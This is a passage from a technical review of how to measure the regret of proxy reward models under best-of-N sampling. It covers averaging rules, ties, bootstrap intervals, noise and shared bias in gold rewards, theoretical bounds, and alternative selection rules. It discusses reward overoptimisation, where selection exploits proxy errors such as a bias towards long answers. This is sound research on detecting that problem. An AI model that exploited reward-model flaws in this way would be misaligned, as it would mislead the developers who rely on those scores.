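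Frick and colleagues plot best-of-K curves up to K = 32 from pools of 32 responses, so the last point uses only one pick per prompt. Each of their five tests has about 512 prompts. If half of the picks are correct, the margin of error on a single test is about 4 percentage points, so small differences between reward models' final scores may be noise. A decline over the last few points of a curve may also be noise. Neighbouring points share most of their responses, so a curve can look smooth even when its estimates are imprecise.

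### Ties and near-ties

Sorting by proxy reward leaves the order of tied responses arbitrary. If A and C had the same proxy reward in the sky example, the result at N = 2 would depend on the order in which the file stored them. The ratio would be 0.89 with C ranked first and 1 with A ranked first. Tied responses should instead share their weights equally. A and C would then each get (2/6 + 3/6)/2 = 5/12, and the ratio would be 0.94. This equals the average result of breaking ties at random, without the added noise. How ties are handled matters most for proxies that often give tied grades, such as the judge in Landesberg's main benchmark.

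Ties in gold reward don't affect the weighted averages, but they leave per-prompt recovery undefined for many subsets, even when a pool has both right and wrong answers. If 16 of the 32 responses to a problem are right, 48% of pairs have two right or two wrong answers. This is one more reason to prefer pooled averaging when the gold reward is a correctness check.

Near-ties can do more damage than exact ties because the evaluator can overlook them. Suppose 31 of 32 candidates have a gold reward of 0.80, the last has 0.48, and the proxy picks that one. The available gain is only 0.01, so recovery is −31. If the other 99 prompts all have a recovery of 0.5, the per-prompt average drops to 0.19. If each of those prompts has an available gain of 0.3, pooled recovery is still 0.49.

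Wang and colleagues had the same problem with a related ratio, the capture index, which is the share of the gain in proxy reward that the gold reward doesn't match. They compute it only when the proxy gain is at least 0.25 standard deviations, because the ratio is unstable below that. They fixed their metrics and decision rules before running each experiment. Recovery can be kept stable in the same way, by requiring a minimum available gain. This minimum is best applied once to each prompt, using the gold rewards of the whole pool. If it were applied to each subset separately, it would exclude many more subsets at small N than at large N, and the points on the curve would no longer describe the same prompts.

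### Confidence intervals

Prompts are the units that vary independently, since the millions of subsets in a pool share the same few responses, and responses to one prompt share that prompt's peculiarities. Landesberg therefore draws 5,000 prompts with replacement from the 5,000 in the benchmark, keeps all the candidates for each drawn prompt together, computes recovery, and repeats this 1,000 times. The 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of the resulting values form the 95% interval. For pooled recovery, each repetition must recompute both the numerator and the denominator. To compare two proxies, the evaluator should compute both recoveries on the same drawn prompts and take the difference, which removes the noise they have in common.

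This procedure also exposes outliers. In the example with one recovery of −31 among 100 prompts, the prompt with that recovery is missing from about 37% of the repetitions and appears two or more times in about 26%. The interval for the per-prompt average runs from −0.45 to 0.5, and its width is almost entirely due to that prompt.

Landesberg also tested how many prompts need gold rewards. The estimator uses a statistical model to predict the results for unlabelled prompts, then corrects the predictions using a random sample of labelled prompts.

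| Prompts with gold rewards | Recovery | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 21.0% | 18.8–23.2% |
| about 2,500 | 20.0% | 17.0–23.0% |
| about 1,250 | 22.2% | 18.1–26.2% |
| about 500 | 23.2% | 17.3–29.1% |

About 500 prompts are enough to show that this judge is better than chance, but not to distinguish a recovery of 20% from one of 25%.

When only some prompts can be labelled, choosing them at random is the safer default. In Landesberg's simulations, labelling the prompts where the proxy's top two scores were closest made the estimate worse, because closeness was a poor guide to where the proxy's errors mattered. Compared with random selection, the variance was 20% higher when a quarter of the prompts had labels and twice as high when half did.

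### What prompt filters do

Frick and colleagues dropped most prompts with fewer than 10% or more than 90% correct responses, for two reasons. When correct answers are rare, some are lucky guesses on multiple-choice questions, with nonsensical reasoning that a good reward model might rightly score low. When nearly all responses are correct, the prompt is too easy. They made exceptions for tests that would otherwise have had very few usable prompts.

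With a pool of 32 responses, the filter keeps prompts with 4 to 28 right responses. This matters most for per-prompt averaging at N = 32, because the filter removes the most extreme values. A wrong pick has a recovery of −31 when 31 responses are right, but −7 when 28 are right.

For pooled recovery, the loss of the very hard prompts matters more, because they carry the most weight at large N. Suppose half the prompts in a test have 16 right responses and half have only 2, and that at N = 32 the proxy picks a right one 80% of the time on the first kind and 20% on the second. Pooled recovery over all prompts is

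(0.30 + 0.14) / (0.50 + 0.94) = 0.30

The filter removes the second kind and leaves 0.30/0.50 = 0.60, which makes the same reward model look twice as good. A proxy that was better at identifying rare correct answers would look worse after filtering, so there is no general correction.

### What the choice of candidates does

Adding Landesberg's deliberately unhelpful response to the four candidates for each prompt raises recovery from 21.0% to 67.2%, agreement on untied pairs from 67.6% to 88.2%, and the overall correlation from 0.47 to 0.82, although the judge is no better at choosing among the original four.

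The bad response raises recovery by lowering the mean. If the available gain among the four ordinary candidates is 1 unit, the judge's picks gain 0.21 units. If the fifth response lowers the mean by 1.41 units and the judge never picks it, the same picks gain 1.62 units out of a possible 2.41, or 67.2%. To lower the mean that much, the bad response would have to score about 7 units below the average of the others. Landesberg's other figures imply that a unit is about 0.085 on the 0-to-1 gold scale, so that gap would be about 0.6, which is plausible for an answer written to be unhelpful. The judge did distinguish ordinary responses from bad ones in 98.2% of the pairs it decided.

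Sampling all candidates from one model might have the opposite effect, since their quality may differ less. Landesberg's only evidence is the 24-prompt pilot, in which recovery was 2.2%. Landesberg gives no interval for this figure and calls the magnitudes preliminary. If prompts vary about as much as in the main benchmark, the pilot's margin of error is about 32 points, so true recovery could be anywhere from −30% to 34%. That range includes both chance performance and the main benchmark's 21.0%. The judge found the best response 27.4% of the time, which is 6.6 prompts, compared with 6 expected by chance.

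The judge in the pilot, GPT-4.1-mini, had a recovery of 43.6% on 500 prompts from the main benchmark, which is below that range. Selecting among samples from one model may therefore be harder. But the pilot also used grades from GPT-5.2 as the gold reward instead of the stored scores, so the drop may have another cause. The 2.2% is too uncertain to use as an estimate, but it is a good reason for developers to test on a few hundred prompts with candidates from the model they plan to deploy.

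### What to report

Readers can interpret or reproduce a recovery figure only if it comes with the following details:

- N, the number of candidates, and M, the size of the pool;
- the model or models that wrote the responses, the temperature, and any responses added on purpose;
- the averaging rule, including how the calculation handles subsets;
- the treatment of ties in proxy reward and in gold reward, with the share of prompts affected;
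- the rule for leaving out prompts, including any minimum available gain, and how many prompts it removed;
- the number of prompts that remain and an interval from resampling them.

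## How far can the gold reward be trusted?

The candidate with the highest gold reward may not be the best one. Errors in the gold reward can make a good proxy look worse than it is, or make a bad proxy look better if it shares those errors.

How serious these errors are depends on the purpose of the experiment. In the overoptimisation experiments of Gao and colleagues and of Coste and colleagues, the gold model's scores were the truth by definition. Coste and colleagues chose a gold model much larger than their proxies because human preferences are probably also more complex than a reward model can capture. An odd preference in such a gold model limits what the experiment shows about people, but it doesn't make the measured regret wrong. When a developer tests a finished reward model, however, the gold reward stands in for human judgement, so its errors become measurement errors.

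### Reward models, correctness checks and human ratings

| | Another reward model | Correctness check | Human ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main cost | Computing time | Writing answer keys or tests | Labour |
| Meaningful distances? | Only if its scores are well calibrated | Yes | Roughly, from ratings; not from single comparisons |
| What it misses | Whatever its training data got wrong | Everything except what it tests | Errors that raters don't notice |

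Only a reward model is practical for scoring large pools of responses. Wang and colleagues' best-of-N experiment had 768,000 responses, which took 67 hours to score on A100 GPUs. At one minute per response, a person would need 12,800 hours, or more than six years of full-time work.

Using a language model to compare responses in pairs costs little when there are few candidates. Wang and colleagues paid $0.29 for 2,100 calls to Claude Haiku 5.5. At that rate, comparing four candidates in every pairing and both orders takes 12 calls and costs less than a fifth of a cent. Comparing 256 candidates takes 65,280 calls and costs about $9 per prompt. Each verdict shows which response is better but not by how much. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) used a gold model of this kind for creative writing and combined many of its A-or-B verdicts into Elo ratings.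 Those ratings are for whole policies, but regret requires a score for each response.

When the gold reward is a correctness check, differences in reward are easy to interpret because each extra right answer counts the same. The check takes little computing time but works only for prompts with a known answer or a set of tests. It also passes a right answer with nonsensical reasoning or an unreadable explanation, and may reject a right answer in an unexpected format.

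Human ratings are closest to what most developers care about, but they are slow to collect and noisy. Zhao and Jun note that people usually find it easier to compare two responses than to give each an absolute score, and that their comparisons are more reliable. Regret, however, requires absolute scores. Even comparisons can differ widely between raters. Duan and colleagues asked two experts to compare a trained model with the original on 50 prompts. One preferred the trained model 26 times and the original 21 times. The other preferred the trained model 25 times and the original 10 times, with 15 ties.

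### Random errors make regret look too high

Suppose each measured gold reward is the true reward plus an independent random error. Let λ be the share of the measured variance within a prompt that comes from the true rewards. If the true rewards have standard deviation σ, the measured ones have standard deviation σ/√λ.

The proxy doesn't know the errors, so they average zero on its picks. In the normal case, where pooled recovery equals the correlation ρ, the pick still gains ρσm_N over the mean, with m_N again the expected maximum of N standard normal draws. But the best measured reward now gains (σ/√λ)m_N, because the highest of N noisy scores is usually high partly by luck. Hence

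measured recovery = ρσm_N / (σm_N/√λ) = ρ√λ

If λ is 0.64, a perfect proxy has a measured recovery of 0.8 and an apparent regret of 0.2. With σ = 1 and 32 candidates, the average gains over the mean are as follows.

| Candidate and score | Gain |
|---|---|
| Truly best candidate, true reward | 2.07 |
| Candidate with the highest measured reward, measured reward | 2.59 |
| Candidate with the highest measured reward, true reward | 1.66 |

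The perfect proxy's picks are worth 2.07, but the evaluator compares them with a standard of 2.59 that no response really meets. The responses that set that standard are worth only 1.66, so the evaluator would penalise the proxy for picking better ones.

This error shrinks every proxy's recovery by the same factor, so with enough prompts the ranking of proxies stays the same. An evaluator who knows λ can correct the measured recovery by dividing it by √λ. To estimate λ, the evaluator can collect two independent ratings of each response and compute their within-prompt correlation, which equals λ if both ratings are equally noisy. Averaging k ratings raises the real share from λ to kλ/(1 + (k − 1)λ). If λ is 0.64, averaging two ratings raises the share to 0.78, and averaging four raises it to 0.88. The perfect proxy's measured recovery then rises from 0.80 to 0.88 with two ratings and to 0.94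 with four.

Two ratings also allow a check that doesn't assume normal distributions. The highest first rating overstates the best response on average. If the evaluator instead finds the candidate with the highest first rating and uses its second rating, the luck disappears, but that candidate may not be the best one, so the result is too low. The true available gain lies between the two. In the example, a proxy with ρ = 0.6 gains 1.24, which gives a recovery between 0.48 and 0.75. (In the normal case, the true available gain is the geometric mean of the two estimates, which gives exactly 0.6.)

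The simple correction can fail badly for correctness checks. Suppose a problem is so hard that all 32 of the language model's responses are wrong, but the check mistakenly passes 2% of wrong answers. At least one response will pass 48% of the time, and the evaluator will then conclude that the proxy should have found a right answer when none exists. This error becomes more likely as N grows because each additional wrong response is another chance for a false pass.

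### Shared errors make regret look too low

The calculation changes if the proxy tends to make the same errors as the gold reward. Let κ be the within-prompt correlation between the proxy reward and the gold reward's error. In the normal case,

measured recovery = ρ√λ + κ√(1 − λ)

Here are three proxies with λ = 0.64.

| Proxy | True recovery (ρ) | κ | Measured recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0 | 0.48 |
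| B | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.72 |
| C | 0.7 | 0 | 0.56 |

Proxy B appears to be the best, but C's picks are better. Shared errors are therefore more dangerous than random ones, because they can change which proxy a developer chooses and can also hide overoptimisation. If the proxy and the gold model both give long answers higher scores, a larger N produces longer picks and both scores keep rising, regardless of what people think of them.

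Averaging more scores helps only if their errors differ. If two gold models both score long answers too high, their average does too. Their correlation also overstates λ, because the shared bias raises it just as real quality does.

Training data is one possible source of shared errors. Duan and colleagues trained their proxies on the Unified-Feedback dataset, and the name of their gold model indicates that it was trained on the same data. A bias in those labels could affect both the proxies and the gold model. A shared bias toward longer responses probably doesn't explain their result, because the standard proxy, whose scores tracked length more closely, still did worse. Other biases in the dataset could have favoured either proxy.

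A shared base model is another possible source, and Wang and colleagues provide more direct evidence about it. Their gold reward was the average of two Skywork-Reward-V2 models, one built on Qwen3 and the other on Llama 3.1. Their proxies came from the Qwen, Llama and OLMo families. Each proxy's correlations with the two gold models differed by at most 0.03, so sharing a family with the gold model made little difference. If the same is true within prompts, switching gold models would change measured recovery by about 0.03 in the normal case.

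Wang and colleagues did find some bias towards responses from a related language model. Under best-of-N sampling, proxies scored responses from their own model family 0.10 to 0.17 standard deviations higher relative to the gold reward, with either gold model. The Qwen-based gold model also scored Qwen responses about 0.05 standard deviations higher than the Llama-based one did, while the Llama-based one showed no such bias towards Llama responses. A fixed bonus of this kind does not affect regret when all candidates come from one language model, but it can when they come from several, as in Landesberg's main benchmark.

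These results are reassuring about shared pretraining but not about shared preference data. The two gold models belong to the same series, so they probably learned from much the same preferences. They agreed on 91.4% of 444 pairs, while two judges from the unrelated Gemma family agreed with the gold models' average on 85.4% and 86.4%. Errors shared by the gold models could explain the gap, but so could noise in the judges. When the judges saw a separate set of pairs in both orders, they chose the same position both times for 15% and 17% of pairs, so their answer in those cases depended on the order.

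Length bias in the gold reward is easier to test. In Wang and colleagues' training pairs, the gold reward scored the shorter response higher 55.6% of the time, so it had no general bias towards long answers. Any evaluator can run this check on existing scores.

### How often do gold models agree with people?

Raychev and colleagues trained their 32-billion-parameter gold model on 21,000 pairs of Reddit stories. On another 1,000 pairs, it chose the story with more votes 79% of the time. The researchers caution that people wrote these stories, so the result may not hold for what a policy writes after training against a reward model. The same concern applies to best-of-N sampling with a large N, which selects unusual responses by design.

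Agreement also depends heavily on the subject. *DualEval* (2026), which proposes a method for evaluating language models, compares two reward models with human choices, excluding ties.

| Domain | Pairs | Proprietary reward model | Public reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 120 | 87.5% | 70.8% |
| Coding | 195 | 73.9% | 57.3% |
| Generic | 376 | 74.2% | 59.6% |
| Miscellaneous | 200 | 71.5% | 65.5% |

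The margins of error are 4 to 8 points, so the public model is barely distinguishable from a coin flip on coding. It would make little sense as the gold reward there, though it might be acceptable for mathematics. An average over all domains would hide this difference.

These percentages understate the quality of the gold models, because a single human choice is also noisy. Coste and colleagues put the typical agreement between human annotators at 60% to 75%. If a share q of people prefer the more popular response in a pair, two random people agree with probability

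q² + (1 − q)²

and a gold model that always knows the more popular response agrees with one random person with probability q. If two people agree on 75% of pairs on average, this ideal gold model would match a single person's choice on between 75% and 85% of pairs, depending on how the disagreement is distributed. If people agree on only 60%, it would match between 60% and 72%. An agreement of 74% could therefore be close to perfect on some tasks and mediocre on others, so an evaluator should always report how often people agree with one another on the same pairs.

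Good agreement on averages can also be misleading. *Beyond the Surface* (2025), a study of whether language models favour their own answers, used the combined verdicts of three models as its gold standard. Over 100 prompts, this standard preferred the larger of two Llama models 66% of the time, and people did so 63% of the time. But the two agreed on only 74% of individual prompts, when unrelated verdicts with the same win rates would have agreed on 54%. Errors in the two directions nearly cancelled in the win rate, but they don't cancel in regret, because taking the best of N candidates favours those whose scores are too high.

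### Does the ranking survive a different gold model?

Zhao and Jun chose two gold models that they had not used in training their proxies, one with 8 billion parameters and one with 70 billion. The new method of selecting training pairs did better than all five alternatives under both gold models, at each of three labelling budgets. Some of the confidence intervals included zero, so the evidence is stronger for the overall pattern than for each comparison. Both gold models were built on Llama 3.1, and a gold model from another family would have been a harder test.

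Other results are less stable. Raychev and colleagues ranked two ways of training reward models by the policies that resulted. When they repeated part of the comparison with a different learned judge, the result was inconclusive overall. Wen and colleagues rotated ten reward models and found that measured overoptimisation also depends on which one is gold.

Wang and colleagues give an example in which the order changes. In some training runs, they audited a share of the responses by replacing the proxy reward with the gold reward and subtracting a penalty if the proxy reward was much too high. They compared the trained policies by gold reward and by how often the two Gemma judges preferred them to the original model.

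| Training | Gold reward, in standard deviations | Win rate according to the judges |
|---|---|---|
| No audits | 1.67 | 66.6% |
| Random audits of 20% of responses | 1.90 | 71.4% |
| Targeted audits of about 8% of responses | 1.67 | 73.1% |

Random audits are clearly best by gold reward, and targeted audits are no better than none. The judges ranked targeted audits first, but only slightly ahead of random audits. Wang and colleagues relied on the judges here because the gold reward had influenced the training and was no longer a neutral measure. A developer who uses a gold model to improve a proxy has the same problem when measuring the proxy's regret with that gold model.

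A few hundred human comparisons can show whether noise in the gold reward or bias it shares with the proxy is the larger problem. On prompts where the proxy and the gold model choose different candidates, the evaluator can show people both choices without saying which is which. If people don't prefer the gold model's choice, most of the measured regret is probably noise in the gold reward. The evaluator can also show people the proxy's choice next to a random candidate. If the gold reward of the proxy's choice is much higher but people have no preference, the proxy and the gold model probably share a bias. With 200 prompts, each test has a margin of error of about 7 percentage points, and neither requires people to rate all N candidates.

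## What does theory guarantee about the regret of best-of-N?

Theoretical papers on best-of-N sampling use "regret" for a different gap. They choose a comparison policy π\* and subtract the average gold reward of the proxy's picks from that policy's average gold reward:

regret against π\* = G(π\*) − G(π_N)

Here G is a policy's average gold reward on one prompt, and π_N is best-of-N sampling with the proxy. This regret is in the units of the gold reward because it isn't divided by anything. The comparison policy doesn't have to choose from the N candidates, so it could be another language model or a policy that always writes the best possible response. If the comparison policy is best-of-N sampling with the gold model, this regret equals average raw regret.

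Suppose 1% of a language model's answers to a problem are right and N is 32. A perfect proxy has no raw regret, but the 32 candidates include a right answer only 28% of the time, so its regret against a policy that always answers correctly is 0.72. The developer could reduce this regret by sampling more answers, but not by improving the proxy.

### Missed responses and overrated responses

With a small N, the candidates may not include a response as good as the comparison policy's. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, measure this risk by coverage,

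C = average of π\*(y)/π₀(y) over responses y written by π\*

where π₀ is the original language model. Despite the name, a large C is bad, because it means that π₀ rarely writes what π\* writes. If π\* writes only right answers, in the same proportions as π₀ does, and a share q of π₀'s answers are right, then C = 1/q. In the example C is 100, and it takes roughly that many samples to find a right answer.

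A larger N makes the candidates more likely to include responses that the proxy overrates. Best-of-N can pick a response only if it is among the candidates, and the probability of that is at most N times its probability in a single draw. So a flaw that affects a share p of responses affects at most a share Np of the picks, and the proxy's average squared error is at most N times as large on the picks as on ordinary responses.

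*Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* combines the two risks in one identity. Let P(π) be a policy's performance according to the proxy, and let π_M be a version of the comparison policy modified so that no response is more than M times as likely as under π₀. Then

regret = [G(π\*) − P(π_M)] + [P(π_M) − P(π_N)] + [P(π_N) − G(π_N)]

The P(π_M) and P(π_N) terms cancel, so the identity always holds. It is useful because each bracket has its own limit:

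- G(π\*) − P(π_M) is the cost of capping the comparison policy, plus any underrating of its responses by the proxy.
- P(π_M) − P(π_N) is the cost of having only N samples. No other way of choosing from the same candidates gets a higher proxy reward than best-of-N, so this cost shrinks quickly once N is well above M.
- P(π_N) − G(π_N) is the proxy's overrating of its own picks, which can grow with N.

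### Guarantees for win rate

The same paper measures performance by win rate instead of average gold reward. Win rate is the probability that a response has a higher gold reward than a fresh response from π₀, with ties counting as half. Without ties, it is the response's average gold percentile, so the size of a difference in gold reward doesn't affect it.

The corresponding proxy error, d, is the share of random response pairs on which proxy and gold reward disagree, or 1 minus pairwise accuracy with ties counted as half. Let X_M be the share of the comparison policy's probability that exceeds the cap of M times π₀. Up to a constant factor,

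win-rate regret ≤ N·d·log(1/d) + X_M, with M = N/log(1/d)

The bound assumes only that the candidates are independent draws and that π₀ can produce every response that π\* produces. The paper also proves that any selection rule based on samples and proxy rewards has regret nearly as large as this bound in some cases, even with the best choice of N. So in the worst case, best-of-N with a well-chosen N is as good as any such rule, apart from the logarithm.

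An evaluator can estimate d from a pool of responses with gold rewards. X_M is easy to compute if the comparison policy draws from the top fraction q of π₀'s responses, because X_M is then zero once M reaches 1/q. For an arbitrary comparison policy, computing X_M requires the probabilities that both models give to the same responses.

Even with d known, the bound is too loose to predict the regret of most reward models. If the hidden constant is 1 and pairwise accuracy is 80%, the first term exceeds 1 from N = 4 onwards, which makes the bound useless because win rate can't differ by more than 1. At 99% accuracy, the bound becomes useless at N = 22. Under the normal model, however, a proxy with 80% accuracy has a recovery of 0.81 at every N.

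A low win-rate regret also doesn't guarantee a high gold reward. Suppose one response in 1,000 has a gold reward of 1 and all others have gold rewards between 0 and 0.01. A proxy that ranks the exceptional response last and the others correctly disagrees with the gold reward on only 0.2% of pairs. With a large N, its picks have a win rate close to 100%, but their gold reward is at most 0.01. A policy that wrote the exceptional response would get 1.

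### Guarantees for average gold reward

To bound average gold reward, Huang and colleagues make a stronger assumption about the proxy. Its numerical scores must be close to the gold rewards, with a root-mean-square error of e over π₀'s responses. With rewards between 0 and 1, and leaving out constants and logarithms, they prove that

regret ≤ C/N + √N·e

once N is somewhat larger than C. The first term is the risk of missing good responses, and the second is the risk of picking overrated ones. The table uses C = 25 and e = 0.01.

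| N | C/N | √N·e | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.35 |
| 300 | 0.08 | 0.17 | 0.26 |
| 1,000 | 0.03 | 0.32 | 0.34 |
| 10,000 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The best N grows in proportion to (C/e)^(2/3), and the bound at that N is proportional to (C·e²)^(1/3).

Regret need not rise just because its upper bound does, so Huang and colleagues also construct cases, with C almost constant, in which regret is about √N·e. The case can differ for each N, so the result doesn't mean that every imperfect proxy gets worse as N grows. With the normal proxy, for example, the gold reward of the picks keeps rising.

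They also show that no selection rule can guarantee a regret below √C·e/4, which is 0.0125 in the example. Best-of-N can't always get close to this limit, but it does better if no single response is much more likely under π\* than under π₀. If the largest ratio π\*/π₀ is 25, rather than just the average ratio, the bound on its regret falls to about 0.12 at N = 115. Correctness checks fit this case when π\* is π₀ conditioned on a correct answer, because every correct answer then has a ratio of 1/q.

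The error e is harder to estimate than d because it depends on the proxy's scale. Doubling every proxy reward changes e but not the picks. An evaluator can first transform the proxy reward to match the gold reward as closely as possible while preserving its order. The remaining error is often too large for the bound to be useful. If a proxy predicts correctness with an error of 0.3, √N·e exceeds 1 from N = 12. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that it may be impossible to know in practice where overoptimisation begins, especially for individual prompts.

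### Selection rules that don't always take the maximum

In best-of-N sampling, N determines both how many responses the proxy scores and how strongly the selection favors high scores. Other selection rules control these separately. To compare the rules, suppose that the language model can write only the four sky answers, each equally likely, and that N is very large. Best-of-N then always returns C, the friendly answer with a muddled sentence.

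| Rule | A | B | C | D | Average gold reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-N | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0.70 |
| Threshold rule, β = 0.5 | 27.5% | 0% | 72.5% | 0% | 0.76 |
| Random choice from the top half | 50% | 0% | 50% | 0% | 0.80 |
| Soft best-of-N, β = 1 | 24% | 11% | 60% | 5% | 0.64 |

The ranking depends on the settings and on the proxy's mistake. If C were really the best answer, all three alternatives would do worse than best-of-N.

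Huang and colleagues' threshold rule gives each response a weight of (proxy reward − t)/β, or zero if that is negative, with t set so that the weights average 1. Responses with proxy rewards well above t are more likely to be returned, but none is certain to be. With the best β, the regret is at most about √C·e, which matches the theoretical limit up to a constant. This guarantee doesn't get worse as N grows. The best β depends on C and e, so it needs tuning in practice.

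In their experiments on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the accuracy of best-of-N rose and then fell as N increased, while the threshold rule avoided the fall. However, according to *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, best-of-N with a well-tuned N mostly outperformed the threshold rule, either in quality or in the number of samples needed. The threshold rule is mainly useful when a developer can't tune N.

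That paper proposes choosing at random from the top 1/M of candidates by proxy reward. This method's win-rate regret is at most about X_M + M·d + 1/N, so increasing N is again safe. For the 99% accurate proxy with a rare flaw, choosing from the top 10% of a very large sample gains about 1.62 standard deviations of gold reward, compared with at most 1.53 for best-of-N at any N. M still matters, because choosing from the top 1% would return only flawed responses.

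### Soft best-of-N and the largest proxy error

Soft best-of-N returns each candidate with probability proportional to exp(β × proxy reward). With β = 0 the choice is random, and as β grows the rule approaches best-of-N. Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues (2025), in *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens*, compare both rules with a policy that always returns a gold-best response. They assume that rewards lie between 0 and 1 and that the proxy's highest score is 1. For very large N, their bounds are

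best-of-N: regret ≤ e_max·(√C_p + √C_g)

soft best-of-N: regret ≤ e_β·(√C_p + √C_g) + log(C_g)/β

Here e_max is the proxy's largest error on any possible response, and e_β lies between the root-mean-square error and e_max. A response sampled from π₀ is gold-best with probability 1/C_g and proxy-best with probability 1/C_p. At finite N, both bounds have an extra term, √(2·log(1 + (C_p − 1)/N)), which shrinks as N grows.

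Suppose C_p and C_g are both 100, the largest error is 0.04 and the root-mean-square error is 0.01. The bound is then 0.80 for best-of-N and about 0.25 for soft best-of-N with β = 100. Aminian and colleagues give a condition under which soft best-of-N has the tighter bound.

A tighter upper bound doesn't show that softening lowers regret, and here the bound for best-of-N is needlessly loose. If no proxy error exceeds e_max, then

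gold reward of the best candidate ≤ its proxy reward + e_max ≤ proxy reward of the pick + e_max ≤ gold reward of the pick + 2e_max

Raw regret is therefore never more than 2e_max, which is 0.08 in the example and below both published bounds. For very large N, the three-part identity also implies that best-of-N satisfies the soft best-of-N bound with e_β replaced by the root-mean-square error and the last term dropped. This bound is never larger than the one for soft best-of-N, so the theory gives no reason to prefer softening.

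The experiment is better evidence. A 1-billion-parameter model answered prompts from a safety test, and a language model judge supplied the gold reward. With a weak reward model, best-of-N got worse at large N, and softening reduced the decline.

The constants are the hardest to estimate. A sample gives only a lower bound on e_max, because the worst error may be on a response that appears once in a billion draws. For long free text, C_p and C_g are also enormous, because any particular response is extremely unlikely.

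Soft best-of-N approaches its large-N behaviour slowly. *ExpBoN* (Liu, Wan and Gündüz, 2026) instead adds exponentially distributed noise to β times each proxy reward and returns the candidate with the highest total. With C_p = 100, the finite-N term in its regret bound falls to 0.01 at about 460 candidates, compared with about 2 million in Aminian and colleagues' bound. Both rules approach the same distribution, which depends on the proxy, so Liu and colleagues warn that approaching it faster need not improve the gold reward and may increase overoptimisation.

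### Penalising unfamiliar responses

*From Curiosity to Caution* (Yu, Wu and Block, 2026) calculates regret exactly in a simplified model where each response is a list of numbers with a joint normal distribution. The gold reward is a weighted sum over some directions in this space, and the proxy adds an error from other directions unrelated to quality. The calculation also requires the relevant and irrelevant parts to be uncorrelated, an assumption the paper doesn't state. This is the normal case again, with σ as the standard deviation of the gold reward and s as that of the proxy's error. The best candidate gains σm_N over the mean, and the best-of-N pick loses a fixed share of that gain, 1 − σ/√(σ² + s²). The pick's gold reward never falls as N grows, so the model doesn't reproduce overoptimisation.

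Pessimistic selection subtracts a penalty of λ times the size of the response's irrelevant part. If λ is large enough, the adjusted score never exceeds the gold reward, so the proxy can't overrate anything. The remaining loss comes from penalising the best candidate, whose irrelevant part is no larger on average than any other response's. Hence

regret of pessimistic selection ≤ λ√T

where T is the total variance of the irrelevant directions and the measure of unfamiliarity is exact. (Yu and colleagues include an extra factor of √(2/π), or 0.80, but it is valid only with a single irrelevant direction.) The bound doesn't depend on N, while the best candidate's gain keeps growing, so recovery approaches 1.

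Best-of-N may lose more than the pessimistic bound only at an N too large to sample. Suppose σ, s and λ are all 1. With one irrelevant direction, the pessimistic bound is 0.80, and best-of-N loses more than that from about N = 190. With 100 such directions, each with a variance of 1, the bound is 10, and best-of-N doesn't lose that much until N exceeds 10^250. In this second case, pessimism would make selection worse at ordinary N, lowering recovery from 0.71 to about 0.63, because the penalty varies between responses for reasons unrelated to quality.

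Nobody knows which directions are irrelevant for a real reward model. Yu and colleagues trained a small network to predict the reward model's internal features on typical responses and used its prediction error as the penalty. They trained the network only on GSM8K, then tested it with a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on GSM8K and two harder benchmarks. The table shows the percentage of correct picks.

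| Test | Proxy alone, best N | Proxy alone, N = 512 | Proxy with penalty, N = 512 | Penalty alone, N = 512 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3 | 71.5 | 81.1 | 80.3 |
| MATH-500 | 11.5 | 8.5 | 10.1 | 11.9 |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 17.3 | 1.7 | 11.0 | 22.1 |

The penalty prevented most of the decline on GSM8K. On the other two tests, selection at N = 512 worked better without the reward model, so the results are better evidence of how bad this proxy was there than of the best way to combine the two scores. Some of the benefit may also come from formatting. In one example that Yu and colleagues examine, the response the penalty moved down was wrong and also lacked the required answer format.

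### Using the bounds with a measured curve

Developers still need a measured regret curve to choose N or compare two reward models, because these bounds allow for the worst proxy with a given average error, and most leave out constants that could change the best N by a large factor. The bounds explain why the gold reward can rise and then fall as N grows, and which quantities determine the N at which it starts to fall.

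The argument that best-of-N picks are at most N times as likely to have a flaw as a single sample also limits how fast errors can grow with N. Best-of-256 is equivalent to running best-of-32 eight times and using the proxy to pick among the eight winners, so the final pick can be wrong only if at least one winner is wrong. If 2% of picks are wrong at N = 32, at most 16% are wrong at N = 256, regardless of the pattern of the proxy's errors. This limit has no unknown constants, but it quickly becomes useless when errors are common. If 20% of picks are wrong at N = 32, the limit reaches 100% at N = 160.

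The same reasoning gives the sample size needed to check directly for rare flaws. A flaw in one response out of 1,000 can affect 63% of the picks at N = 1,000. To rule out a flaw that common with 95% confidence, an evaluator would have to examine about 3,000 random responses and find none with the flaw.

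## Does low regret on samples predict a better trained model?

Regret directly measures the gold reward lost in best-of-N sampling. If the gold reward, prompts, language model and N all match the intended use, regret in use will equal regret in the test, apart from sampling error. When a developer trains a policy on the reward model instead, regret on samples from the model before this training can at most predict how good the trained policy will be. Pairwise accuracy is easier to measure, and experiments so far don't show that regret predicts training results better.

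### Ten reward models with different amounts of noise

In the most systematic test, Wen and colleagues used ten reward models in turn as gold model and proxy, which gives 90 ordered pairs. All ten started from the same 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model and were trained on about 105,000 preference pairs, with a different share of labels flipped for each. For each pair of models, the researchers measured how often the proxy and gold model agreed on the RewardBench responses. They then optimised a Llama 3 policy against the proxy, using 2,733 prompts and both best-of-1,280 sampling and PPO without a KL penalty. They calculated the normalised drop ratio for each method, which for best-of-N sampling is pooled recovery.

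| Relation between accuracy and the drop ratio | Best-of-1,280 | PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Spearman correlation | 0.753 | 0.610 |
| Pearson correlation | 0.752 | 0.640 |
| Kendall correlation | 0.656 | 0.465 |
| Mean reciprocal rank | 0.633 | 0.517 |

The last row shows how well accuracy identifies the best proxy. The value would be 1 if the most accurate proxy always led to the best policy, and choosing one of the nine at random would give 0.31. Accuracy is therefore useful for choosing a proxy, but the most accurate proxy is often not the best. Proxies with similar accuracy also led to quite different drop ratios under both methods.

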